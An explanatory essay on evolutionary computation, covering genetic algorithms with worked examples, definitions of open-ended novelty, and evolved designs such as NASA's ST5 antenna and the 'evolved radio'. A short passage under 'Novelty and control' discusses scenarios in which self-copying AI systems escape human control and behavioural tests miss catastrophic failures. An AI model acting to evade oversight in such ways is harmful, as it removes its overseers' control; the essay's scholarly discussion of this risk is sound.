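# Can evolutionary computation produce genuine novelty, and will machines evolve beyond human control?

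## How evolution is run inside a computer

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that solve problems, or fill simulated worlds, by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting candidates. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store, such as a timetable, the shape of a machine part, a robot's controller or another program. In the best-known method, the genetic algorithm, each candidate is a string of symbols that the computer mutates and recombines. *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (Miikkulainen and Forrest, 2021) mentions uses including repairing software bugs, designing neural networks and finding recipes for growing crops. Biologists run similar software to study evolution itself, partly because it is quick. Bacteria take nearly a year to pass through 2,000 generations, while most digital systems take under an hour, according to *Digital Evolution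 for Ecology Research* (Dolson and Ofria, 2021).

### The loop and its vocabulary

Evolutionary computation borrows its logic from Darwin. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) reduces that logic to three conditions: the members of a population vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit their parents' characteristics. When all three hold, the variants that help reproduction become more common over time. None of the conditions requires cells or DNA, so they can apply to strings of digits in a computer's memory as well as to finches. If one condition fails, adaptation stops. For example, selection cannot change a population of identical strings, and a good string's advantages are lost if its copies do not resemble it.

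A programmer writes evolution as a loop. The computer creates a population of random candidates and scores each one. It picks parents, favoring those with high scores, makes altered copies of them, and replaces some or all of the old population with the copies. It then scores the new population and repeats the process until it has run a set number of rounds or some candidate is good enough.

Suppose a courier has eight parcels and a van that cannot hold them all. A string of eight binary digits, or bits, can record which parcels to take, so 01101010 means "take parcels 2, 3, 5 and 7". The string is the genotype, the inherited code of a candidate. The loaded van is the phenotype, the design or behaviour that the code produces. A person writes the fitness function, which gives each candidate a score that determines whether the computer copies it. Here the score might be the total value of the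 load, or zero if the parcels do not fit.

Mutation and recombination act on the genotype, while the fitness function scores the phenotype. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015) points out that this makes the software easy to reuse, because only the fitness function and the translation from genotype to phenotype depend on the problem. The fitness function is often the only information the algorithm has about the problem. Computing it takes about 99% of the work in most practical cases, according to *Evolutionary Computing*, an introduction to these algorithms.

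The search space is the set of all candidates that an encoding can express. Eight bits give 2⁸ = 256 candidates, which a computer could check one by one. With 300 parcels there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to check. The algorithm can propose only what the encoding can express. It cannot propose cutting a parcel in half or hiring a second van, because no eight-bit string stands for either.

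### One generation by hand

In a toy example of these steps, the candidates are again strings of eight bits, and fitness is now the number of ones, so the best possible string is 11111111. The population has four strings, whose fitnesses add up to 12. Under selection in proportion to fitness, a string's chance of becoming a parent at each draw is its fitness divided by 12.

| | String | Fitness | Chance at each draw | Expected copies in four draws |
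|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01101010 | 4 | 4/12 | 1.33 |
| B | 11110100 | 5 | 5/12 | 1.67 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.33 |
| D | 10000010 | 2 | 2/12 | 0.67 |

To make the draws, the computer assigns the numbers 1 to 4 to A, 5 to 9 to B, 10 to C, and 11 and 12 to D. It then picks four random numbers between 1 and 12. If they are 7, 3, 11 and 5, the parents are B, A, D and B again, and C has died out. Mean fitness has risen from 3 to 4, slightly above the 3.83 that this rule gives on average. Selection has changed the proportions of the strings in the population without adding any new ones.

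The next step is crossover, the usual form of recombination. The computer pairs B with A, cuts both after the fourth bit and swaps the tails. This turns 1111|0100 and 0110|1010 into 11111010, with six ones, and 01100100, with three. The children have nine ones between them, as their parents did, so the mean has not changed. But the best string has improved, because it joins the good first half of B to the better second half of A. The other pair, D and B, passes through uncut.

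None of the four original strings has a one in the last position, so selection and crossover alone could never produce anything better than 11111110. Mutation can put a one there by flipping the bit. Genetic algorithms usually let each bit flip independently with a small probability. Suppose that the only bit to flip in this generation is the last bit of the best child, which changes from 11111010 to 11111011. That was lucky, because six of the eight possible flips in that string would have made it worse.

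| Stage | Population | Mean fitness | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01101010, 11110100, 00100000, 10000010 | 3 | 5 |
| After selection | 11110100, 01101010, 10000010, 11110100 | 4 | 5 |
| After crossover | 11111010, 01100100, 10000010, 11110100 | 4 | 6 |
| After mutation | 11111011, 01100100, 10000010, 11110100 | 4.25 | 7 |

Counting ones is an unusually easy problem, since any string that still has a zero is one flip away from a better string. It becomes hard if the string 00000000 scores 20 and every other score stays the same. Then 11111111, which scores 8, is a local optimum, meaning a candidate that no small change improves, although better ones exist. Any single flip lowers its score to 7, and a population moving towards 00000000 one flip at a time would have to get worse seven times before it reached the score of 20. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, in which populations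 climb peaks easily and have trouble crossing valleys.

Real algorithms often get stuck on such peaks. Miikkulainen and Forrest observe that most of them use much stronger selection than nature does, so slightly harmful mutations vanish almost at once and the population soon converges on a local optimum. Eiben and Smith stress that searching with a whole population and some randomness is still less likely to get stuck than most other search methods. These algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best candidate, and Eiben and Smith prefer to call them "approximizers".

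### Evolving programs

In genetic programming, the candidates are programs or formulas. The usual genotype is a tree, with operations such as "plus" and "times" at the branching points and variables or numbers at the tips. Mutation replaces part of the tree with a new random branch. Crossover swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of the other.

Suppose a computer is searching for a formula that gives the measurements −1, 1 and 5 for x = 1, 2 and 3. One parent is (x + 1) × x, which misses the measurements by a total of 15, and the other is (x × x) − 3, which misses by 2. If the computer swaps the branch (x + 1) in the first parent with the branch 3 in the second, one child is 3 × x, which misses by 13, and the other is (x × x) − (x + 1), which fits exactly. Eiben and Smith describe a full version of this procedure, with fitness defined as the inverse of the total error. The computer chooses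 50 parents from a population of 100 formulas and pairs them at random. Each pair produces two children, and the next generation consists of the 50 children, after mutation, and their 50 parents.

Trees can grow during a run, so the search space has no fixed size unless the programmer sets a limit. The method can change the form of a solution as well as the numbers in it. Eiben and Smith cite work by Widera and colleagues on predicting how proteins fold, which requires a formula for the energy of each possible shape. Standard methods use a weighted sum of energy terms. Widera's group let genetic programming combine the terms in more elaborate ways, using terms and operations that people had chosen, and the best evolved formula guided the prediction significantly better.

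### Scored and emergent fitness

In all the examples so far, a person wrote the fitness function and a master program copied the strings, which are inert data. *In Vivo Veritas*, Eiben's paper on evolving physical objects, calls the master program a "central evolutionary agency that orchestrates selection and reproduction".

Other systems have no fitness function. Their candidates are programs that contain the instructions for copying themselves, and they compete for limited memory or processor time. A famous example is Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s. A program in Tierra is fit if it leaves many copies, for whatever reason. This is called emergent fitness. An observer works out which programs were fit after the copying has happened, much as a biologist does with animals, whereas a fitness function produces a score first and that score causes the copying.

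People confuse the two designs because both are called evolution and both involve something called "fitness". Some systems also combine them. *Digital Evolution* describes Avida, a platform biologists use for experiments, in which programs copy themselves but get extra processor time for performing tasks the experimenter has chosen. Dolson and Ofria name several platforms, including Geb and EcoSim, in which fitness comes purely from interactions between organisms. A person still writes the instruction set and the rules of the world for these platforms, but nobody specifies which organisms should win.

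Channon and Damper, who compared the two designs, argue that scored systems such as traditional genetic algorithms are "fundamentally inadequate" for producing complex entities beyond what people could design by hand. The success of scored systems at engineering problems does not refute this strong claim, because those problems have goals that someone can write down.

### Origins

Both designs are about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine", changing it and keeping the changes that worked. He compared this process to evolution, with the "judgment of the experimenter" in place of natural selection. Nils Barricelli ran the other kind of experiment in 1953, on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His candidates were numbers that reproduced and mutated in the machine's memory,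 and parasites and separate species appeared among them spontaneously, according to the Institute's *Nils A. Barricelli*. John Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) established the genetic algorithm, and John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) did the same for evolving programs. For the three decades after Barricelli's experiment, most researchers wanted a practical tool for optimisation. Interest in evolving digital life revived only in the mid-1980s, according to Taylor and colleagues.

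### What "neo-Darwinian" means, and what the software leaves out

Darwin had no good theory of heredity. In the twentieth century, biologists combined natural selection with Mendel's genetics. As is typical in the computing literature, *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds* (2016) treats that synthesis as the foundation of the field. A neo-Darwinian explanation says that adaptation results from selection acting on inherited variation that arises without foresight, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful. The toy algorithm follows this rule, since the score doesn't affect which bit the computer flips.

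Many programs do not make their changes blindly. Turing noted that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". Many later algorithms bias their changes towards what has scored well, a departure from what *GUIDE* (2007), a paper on a general tool for building such algorithms, calls "the pure Darwinian dogma". Some recent systems use a language model to propose the changes.

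Most of this software also omits a good deal of biology. An organism's genes take part in a long process of growth that its surroundings also influence, whereas a typical genetic algorithm translates genotype into phenotype with a simple formula. Organisms also live among other organisms, and Dolson and Ofria describe how every action of one shifts the fitness landscape for the rest. A written fitness function normally stays the same throughout a run. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, emphasise that in nature the way variation, selection and inheritance work also changes over evolutionary time, because development, ecological relationships and modes of reproduction themselves evolve.

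It is less clear how much these omissions matter. In *From artificial evolution to computational evolution* (2006), Banzhaf, Beslon, Christensen and six colleagues called the basic assumptions of evolutionary algorithms outdated and wanted them rebuilt on current biology. Yet researchers who added paired chromosomes with dominant and recessive genes had little success, according to Miikkulainen and Forrest, and encodings that imitate development often do no better than direct ones. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (published in Italian in 1954 and in English translation in 2026), Barricelli argued that reproduction, mutation and survival of the fittest were not sufficient to start a process like biological evolution. He thought at least one more principle was necessary and proposed symbiosis, the joining of simple replicators into larger ones that need each other.

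### Novelty and control

Barricelli's doubt leads to one of the two large questions about evolutionary computation, which is whether such software can keep producing new kinds of things or only rearranges what its programmers put in. The eight-bit algorithm only rearranges, because the choice of encoding fixed its 256 possible results. Richer systems are harder to judge, though Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, thought that even the most sophisticated algorithms of the time ran out of new things fairly quickly, whereas life on Earth has kept producing them for billions of years.

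Whether machines will evolve to surpass people and escape their control depends on who decides which machines get copied. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose parts, learning rules or deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which systems copy themselves and selection arises without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks they overstate how near the danger is. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that whether evolution by selection makes AI selfish or dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

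Whether evolution in a computer can produce novelty does not determine whether people can control it. A genetic algorithm could surprise engineers for years and still run only when somebody started it. A computer worm that copies itself unchanged from machine to machine invents nothing, but it may be very hard to stop. Emergent fitness does not prove that a system can escape either, since Barricelli's numbers had it and existed only inside one machine in Princeton. The two questions are connected when people breed systems for ability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their phenotype, and that tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

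## What would count as genuine novelty

Whether software can produce something new depends on what "new" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things. Five cases help separate these meanings: a stream of random digits, a program that counts upwards for ever, a program that prints every possible book of a million characters, a chess engine's new opening, and the first animals that flew. Most people would probably say that the first three involve no real novelty, even though they all keep producing strings nobody has seen before. They would call the opening new within chess, and flight new in a stronger sense. A definition that conflicts with these judgements needs a good argument.

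### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In 1950 Turing discussed this as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he took Lovelace to mean only that she had no evidence that the machines of her day could originate anything. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, able to imitate any other digital machine if it had enough storage and speed. So if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough of both.

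He then considered a stronger version, that a machine can "never do anything really new", and asked whether people can, since a person's original work may be only "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He preferred to phrase the objection as the claim that machines never surprise us, because that can be checked. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, and answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

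This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that programmers must foresee whatever their programs do, but surprise is too easy to produce to be a sign of originality. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. The answers were hardly original, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from them to predict the next one.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

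In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished creative ideas from those that are "merely new". She counted an idea as creative only if it was new, surprising and valuable. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024), the standard definition of creativity requires novelty and value, and some people add surprise. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out Pythagoras' theorem alone has been creative in the first sense, even though people have known the theorem for more than two thousand years.

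In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden distinguished three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar connections between familiar ideas, such as comparing an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity searches what she called a conceptual space, such as a game or a musical style, for things its rules already permit. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. The eight-bit genetic algorithm can combine and explore, but it cannot transform its own encoding.

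Boden thought that AI programs had modelled all three forms of creativity, some of them impressively. She thought the question of whether computers could "really" be creative was philosophical and had no clear answer. Researchers can therefore study what kind of novelty a program produces without first deciding whether it has a mind. But they need a way to tell when the rules of a space have changed, and Boden's definitions leave that to judgement.

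### Changes to the model and to its vocabulary

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) proposed a more explicit test in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*. An observer describes a system with a model written in a vocabulary, which they call a meta-model and compare to the key of a map. When something changes, the observer checks whether the model can still describe the system. If it can't, either the model needs a new entry or the vocabulary needs a new concept.

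In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), Taylor kept these three grades but renamed them because "innovation" and "emergence" already had too many meanings.

| What has to change | Term in 2016 | Term in 2019 | Example from a world of simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Variation | Exploratory novelty | Limbs of a new length |
| The model | Innovation | Expansive novelty | Legs, where creatures had only slithered |
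| The vocabulary | Emergence | Transformational novelty | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

Banzhaf and colleagues count flipping a bit in a fixed-length string only as variation. They count growing a tree in genetic programming as innovation, because a bigger tree can vary in more ways. Their main example of emergence is a new level of organisation, as when single cells first formed animals and plants. Taylor finds a similar idea in the biologist C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1969 that evolution needs mutations that can "rewrite the programmes" rather than only insert new parameters into existing ones.

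Taylor chose the new names to echo Boden's, but the categories match only loosely. Taylor counts recombining existing components as exploratory, while Boden treated combination as a separate category.

The two schemes also disagree about what makes a system open-ended, meaning able to keep producing novelty without settling down. Banzhaf and colleagues exclude variation, however long it lasts. For example, a running car changes constantly but keeps the same parts. Taylor includes exploratory novelty if it is adaptive and ongoing, because a fixed space can have more useful points than evolution could visit in the lifetime of the universe.

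They also disagree about repeated innovations. Powered flight evolved at least four times, first in insects and later in pterosaurs, birds and bats. Banzhaf and colleagues hold that only the first case can be emergence, because observers add flight to their vocabulary after it. Taylor compares every novelty with the model observers had at the start, so an earlier case does not disqualify a later one. All four count as transformational because each opened up new possibilities for the animals concerned. Fixing the baseline also guards against hindsight. Banzhaf and colleagues concede that the appearance of a species does not count as new for an observer whose model already contains it.

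Both schemes depend on somebody's choice of model. So do the statistics researchers use to track novelty in running systems, because they count new components and somebody has to decide which ones are new.

### Hard to predict, but easier with practice

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the observer into the definition itself. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, strategies or organisms. An observer watches them, learns from them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error about artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

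- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that someone who stopped learning today would always encounter a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. For example, a student might read a laboratory's papers in order. If the student knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations would be hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper helps with the ones after it. The researcher Lisa Soros expects an open-ended system to surprise people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

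Hughes and colleagues offer a second version based on data compression, and they conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. In this version, later artifacts take more digits to describe, and a longer history shortens the description of any given artifact.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Suppose a system keeps designing new aircraft. It can be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn anything from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who already knows them all.

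The two conditions don't require an artifact to be valuable. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues pointed out in *OMNI* (2023) that an AI system can face countless tasks that are learnable but uninteresting, such as minor variations of tasks it has already learned. Hughes and colleagues leave the question of value to the observer, who chooses how to measure errors and so decides which features of an artifact matter. For example, a student may ignore a paper's font and study its method. This is reasonable, but it means somebody has to decide what is valuable before applying the definition.

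### Information that earns a reward

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026), Zhu and Van Roy argue that novelty and learnability are not enough, because an agent could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They propose a definition of open-ended learning for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and the hidden facts that determine the average rewards stay the same.

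Their central concept is the bit-equivalent of a reward, the least information about the hidden facts that an agent needs in order to earn that much on average. In symbols,

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

Here θ stands for the hidden facts, A for the action and I for mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reveals about the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent per round so far grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

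Most standard problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the best one, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed three bits. With infinitely many machines whose payouts are independent, the average bit-equivalent still grows no faster than the logarithm of time, which comes to about 20 bits after a million rounds.

Zhu and Van Roy also constructed an environment that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% are positive and guessing loses points on average. An agent that knows the values of twelve switches and turns on only the positive ones can expect about one point. There are always more switches to learn about, and learning about them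 always raises the expected reward. An agent that considers only a fixed number of switches eventually stops improving, while one that enlarges the set at a suitable rate achieves open-ended learning. A variant with rewards of only 0 or 1 also passes, so rewards need not grow without limit.

### The five cases

The table applies each definition to the five cases. "Yes" means the case counts as novel or the process behind it counts as open-ended.

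| Case | Surprise | New, surprising and valuable | Change of model or vocabulary | Novelty and learnability | Bit-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Counting for ever | No | No | Depends on the model | Depends on the observer | No |
| Every possible book | Rarely | Yes, for a few books | No | Depends on the order | No |
| New chess opening | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Depends on the model | Yes, for strong players | No |
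| First flying animals | Nobody was there | Yes, transformational | Yes, on most vocabularies | Only as part of a sequence | Does not apply |

Random digits pass the test of surprise but fail the other tests. Hughes and colleagues discuss a television that shows pure noise. A viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and from then on no future screen is harder to predict than any other, so novelty fails. If somebody keeps switching the set to random channels, the viewer may keep seeing new things, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so learnability fails. Noise also has a bit-equivalent of zero, because no information can help an agent earn more when rewards are random whatever it does.

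Counting is harder to exclude as a source of novelty. If an observer models the output as a whole number, every step is variation. If the model allows at most three digits, 1,000 is an innovation by the standard of Banzhaf and colleagues, and an observer who keeps extending the model by one digit will record innovations forever.

Novelty and learnability can fail in a similar way. Imagine an observer watching a counter go up by one, who always guesses that later numbers will equal the last one she saw. After seeing 10, she is wrong by 10 about the twentieth number and by 20 about the thirtieth, so later numbers are harder for her to predict. After seeing 15, she is wrong by only 5 about the twentieth, so more history helps. Both conditions hold for ever, so the counter is open-ended for her. Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers would eventually agree if their predictions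 approximated Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable pattern and favours simple ones. Such an observer would quickly discover the rule "add one". But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so in practice somebody still has to decide which observers are reasonable. The bit-equivalent avoids this problem. If an agent earns whatever number it names, it can earn more and more without learning anything, and the bit-equivalent stays at zero.

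With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1,477,121 possible books of a million characters. One of them is a great novel that nobody has written. Taken by itself, that book meets all of Boden's requirements: it is new, surprising and valuable. But a program that prints every possible book cannot distinguish the novel from the rest, and a reader who found it would have done the creative work.

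Hughes and colleagues think the order of the books matters. The books are as predictable as counting when arranged alphabetically, and they are noise when arranged at random. But they also think that a person who reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity may find them open-ended until memory runs out. The books could also count as open-ended if somebody arranged a suitable selection of them as a course of study, though the novelty would then come from whoever chose the order.

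The chess opening shows the strength of the observer-relative definition. Hughes and colleagues analyse a similar case, the Go program AlphaGo. During training it produced winning strategies with moves that professionals would almost never have chosen. People improved their results against it by studying its play, and it then found new strategies that beat them again. It was therefore open-ended for experts. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from such unusual moves.

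Other definitions do worse here. If the model consists of the rules of chess, a brilliant opening and a pointless one both count as variation, and if the model is a list of known openings, both count as innovations. The bit-equivalent excludes chess because the game has a finite number of strategies, just as a row of eight slot machines allows eight choices. That is correct for an infinite future but of little use to a chess player, who will never come close to trying them all.

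Flight is the best case for grading novelty by vocabulary, but the result depends on which concepts the observer starts with. Someone whose only concept of movement is "moving on land" needs a new concept to describe a dragonfly. Someone who starts with "moving through a fluid", which already covers fish, may need only a new value for the fluid's density. Taylor therefore offers flight only as a "potential" example. The criteria of novelty and learnability apply to the whole sequence of organisms, and they distinguish flight from a new wing colour only by how badly an observer would have predicted it. The bit-equivalent does not apply, because organisms change the conditions that other organisms face, and Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that they have not yet extended their definition to changing environments.

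### Four questions to ask of any example

No definition handles all five cases well, partly because the definitions address different questions. Asking four separate questions about each example is more useful.

A result can be new to some people and not to others. Lovelace's objection concerns the people who program and instruct the machine, so a result they did not foresee counts against her objection. An engineer in another field may already know the same result, in which case it is not historically new.

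Transformational novelty is new in kind, not only in detail: it cannot be described in the terms that sufficed for everything before it. Anyone who claims to have found it should be able to state those earlier terms, and ideally wrote them down before the run began. Terms chosen afterwards can easily make a result look revolutionary or trivial.

Someone also has to judge whether a result is valuable. In a scored system, that is the person who wrote the fitness function or an engineer who uses the result. In a system with emergent fitness, a variant's traits can help it survive but be useless to everyone else.

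A final question is whether a system produces novelty once or without end. Turing compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing, and he asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way. Strictly endless novelty may be impossible in a finite universe, and there are proofs that no general method could detect it. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that the number of basic parts grows exponentially with the number of levels of organisation. If every entity contains 1,000 entities from the level below, ten levels require 10³⁰ basic parts. They therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are effectively open-ended, which produce enough novelty for the purpose at hand. The practical question is how long a system keeps producing novelty.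 Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion variants. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

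## Evolved designs that nobody foresaw

Evolutionary algorithms have produced working designs that their users had not imagined and sometimes could not explain. The most famous examples date from the 1990s and early 2000s. In all of them, a person set the goal by writing the fitness function, and what surprised people was how the design reached it.

### Matching human inventors

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, called a machine-made result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria:

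- Someone has patented it, it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it appeared.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It deserves publication as a new scientific result, whoever or whatever made it.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to an old problem that people have solved better and better.
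- It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field at the time of its discovery.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Koza counted at least 76 results from genetic programming that passed. Several re-created patented electronics, including a filter circuit that George Campbell patented in 1917 and part of an amplifier that Sidney Darlington patented in 1953. According to Koza, most of the results that performed the function of a patented invention did so in a new way, though 11 of the 21 such results on an earlier list infringed the patents. In 2005, he and two colleagues received a patent for evolved controllers, which hold a machine or process at a set value, and evolved rules for tuning them. These outperformed standard ones. In Salon's *When machines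 breed* (2004), the NASA engineer Jason Lohn also noted that a number of algorithms had produced designs other inventors had already patented.

Patent offices are supposed to reject ideas that a skilled engineer would find obvious, so these results count against the view that programs can only produce the obvious. But a rediscovered filter is not historically new, and some of the criteria are easy to meet. One football-playing program qualified by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. None of the eight criteria requires a result to be new in kind. Koza observed that many of the results came from encodings that used the representations engineers in the field ordinarily use, so an evolved filter is usually a new arrangement of familiar parts.

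### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, consisted of three satellites of about 25 kilograms, each with one antenna on top and one underneath. An antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and work at two frequencies. Linden, Hornby and colleagues encoded each candidate design as a tree of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The software followed the instructions to build one arm, placed four copies of it around a central axis and simulated the resulting antenna. The fitness function penalised weak signals in the required directions and a poor electrical match with the radio. The first design process took about 10 hours, according to SpaceNews.

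While engineers were testing the resulting antenna, NASA changed the mission's orbit. The satellites now needed some signal straight overhead, where the symmetrical four-armed design provided none. The team switched to a single unbranched arm, revised the fitness function and had a new antenna within a month. On 22 March 2006, it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved ones achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months and the conventional one about five.

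The antenna is a crookedly bent wire, and Linden and colleagues thought an expert would have been unlikely to design it. But it is new only in its details. The engineers had decided in advance that it would be a certain type of wire, and they made the largest design change themselves by going from four arms to one.

### A circuit fitted to its chip

A simulator contains only the physics programmed into it. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, instead tested every candidate on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of logic cells that a computer can quickly rewire. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

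The task would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time such slow waves, and many people thought the task impossible. He started with 50 random strings. Each circuit received ten half-second bursts of tone, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever it received. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 the last flaws disappeared. The experiment ran for two to three weeks while Thompson worked on something else.

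Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse if Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range that had occurred in the laboratory during the run, but it made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

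Digital designers describe such a chip as logic gates connected by wires. That description cannot explain why an unconnected cell affects the circuit, so to them the circuit is new in kind. It is less new to a physicist, who already knows that the gates are groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Thompson had also chosen the input through which the tone arrived.

### The oscillator that became a radio

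In a later experiment, some evolved circuits used an input that nobody had provided. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. He aimed for a frequency of 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell provided ten transistors and no capacitors. He plugged the transistors into a board of electronic switches that let a computer connect them in any combination.

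Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave selection nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output as well, even if it was only noise:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest sampled frequencies, and k a constant. The 20 samples took two milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. Signals of 60 hertz or less received a score of only a, because Layzell did not want to mistake the 50-hertz hum of the British mains for oscillation.

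Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough during the brief test to pass for oscillation. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which let the circuit respond to very faint signals. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near.

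Layzell had not specified an aerial or a receiver, and the score contained no term for radio waves. The board and its switches were meant only to connect the transistors. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built a sensor in a similar way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where iron threads grew along the paths of the strongest current and dissolved elsewhere. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current but did not specify what form the threads should take. In about half a day he had a network of threads that could distinguish a 50-hertz sound from a 100-hertz one. He also grew networks that responded to magnetism or acidity.

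Bird and Layzell think a device can form a new sensor if it exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of disturbance. They consider this practically impossible in simulation, because a programmer must decide beforehand which stimuli exist and how each one affects each part. A simulation detailed enough to include the radio waves from the next desk could in principle produce the same kind of sensor, but nobody would simulate those waves without already suspecting that they mattered.

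The radio is the best candidate in this group for novelty in kind. Layzell fixed the parts list and the formula before the run, and they covered only transistors, switches and properties of the output. Those terms can't explain the radio, because the explanation needs an outside signal and something to receive it. The case is imperfect, though. The 60-hertz rule shows that Layzell had already thought of one stray signal. Radio was about a century old, so the result was new only to the experiment. And any length of wire picks up radio waves, so selection used an existing sensitivity. Evolution in animals does this too, since the bones of the mammalian ear could carry vibrations before they had anything to do with hearing.

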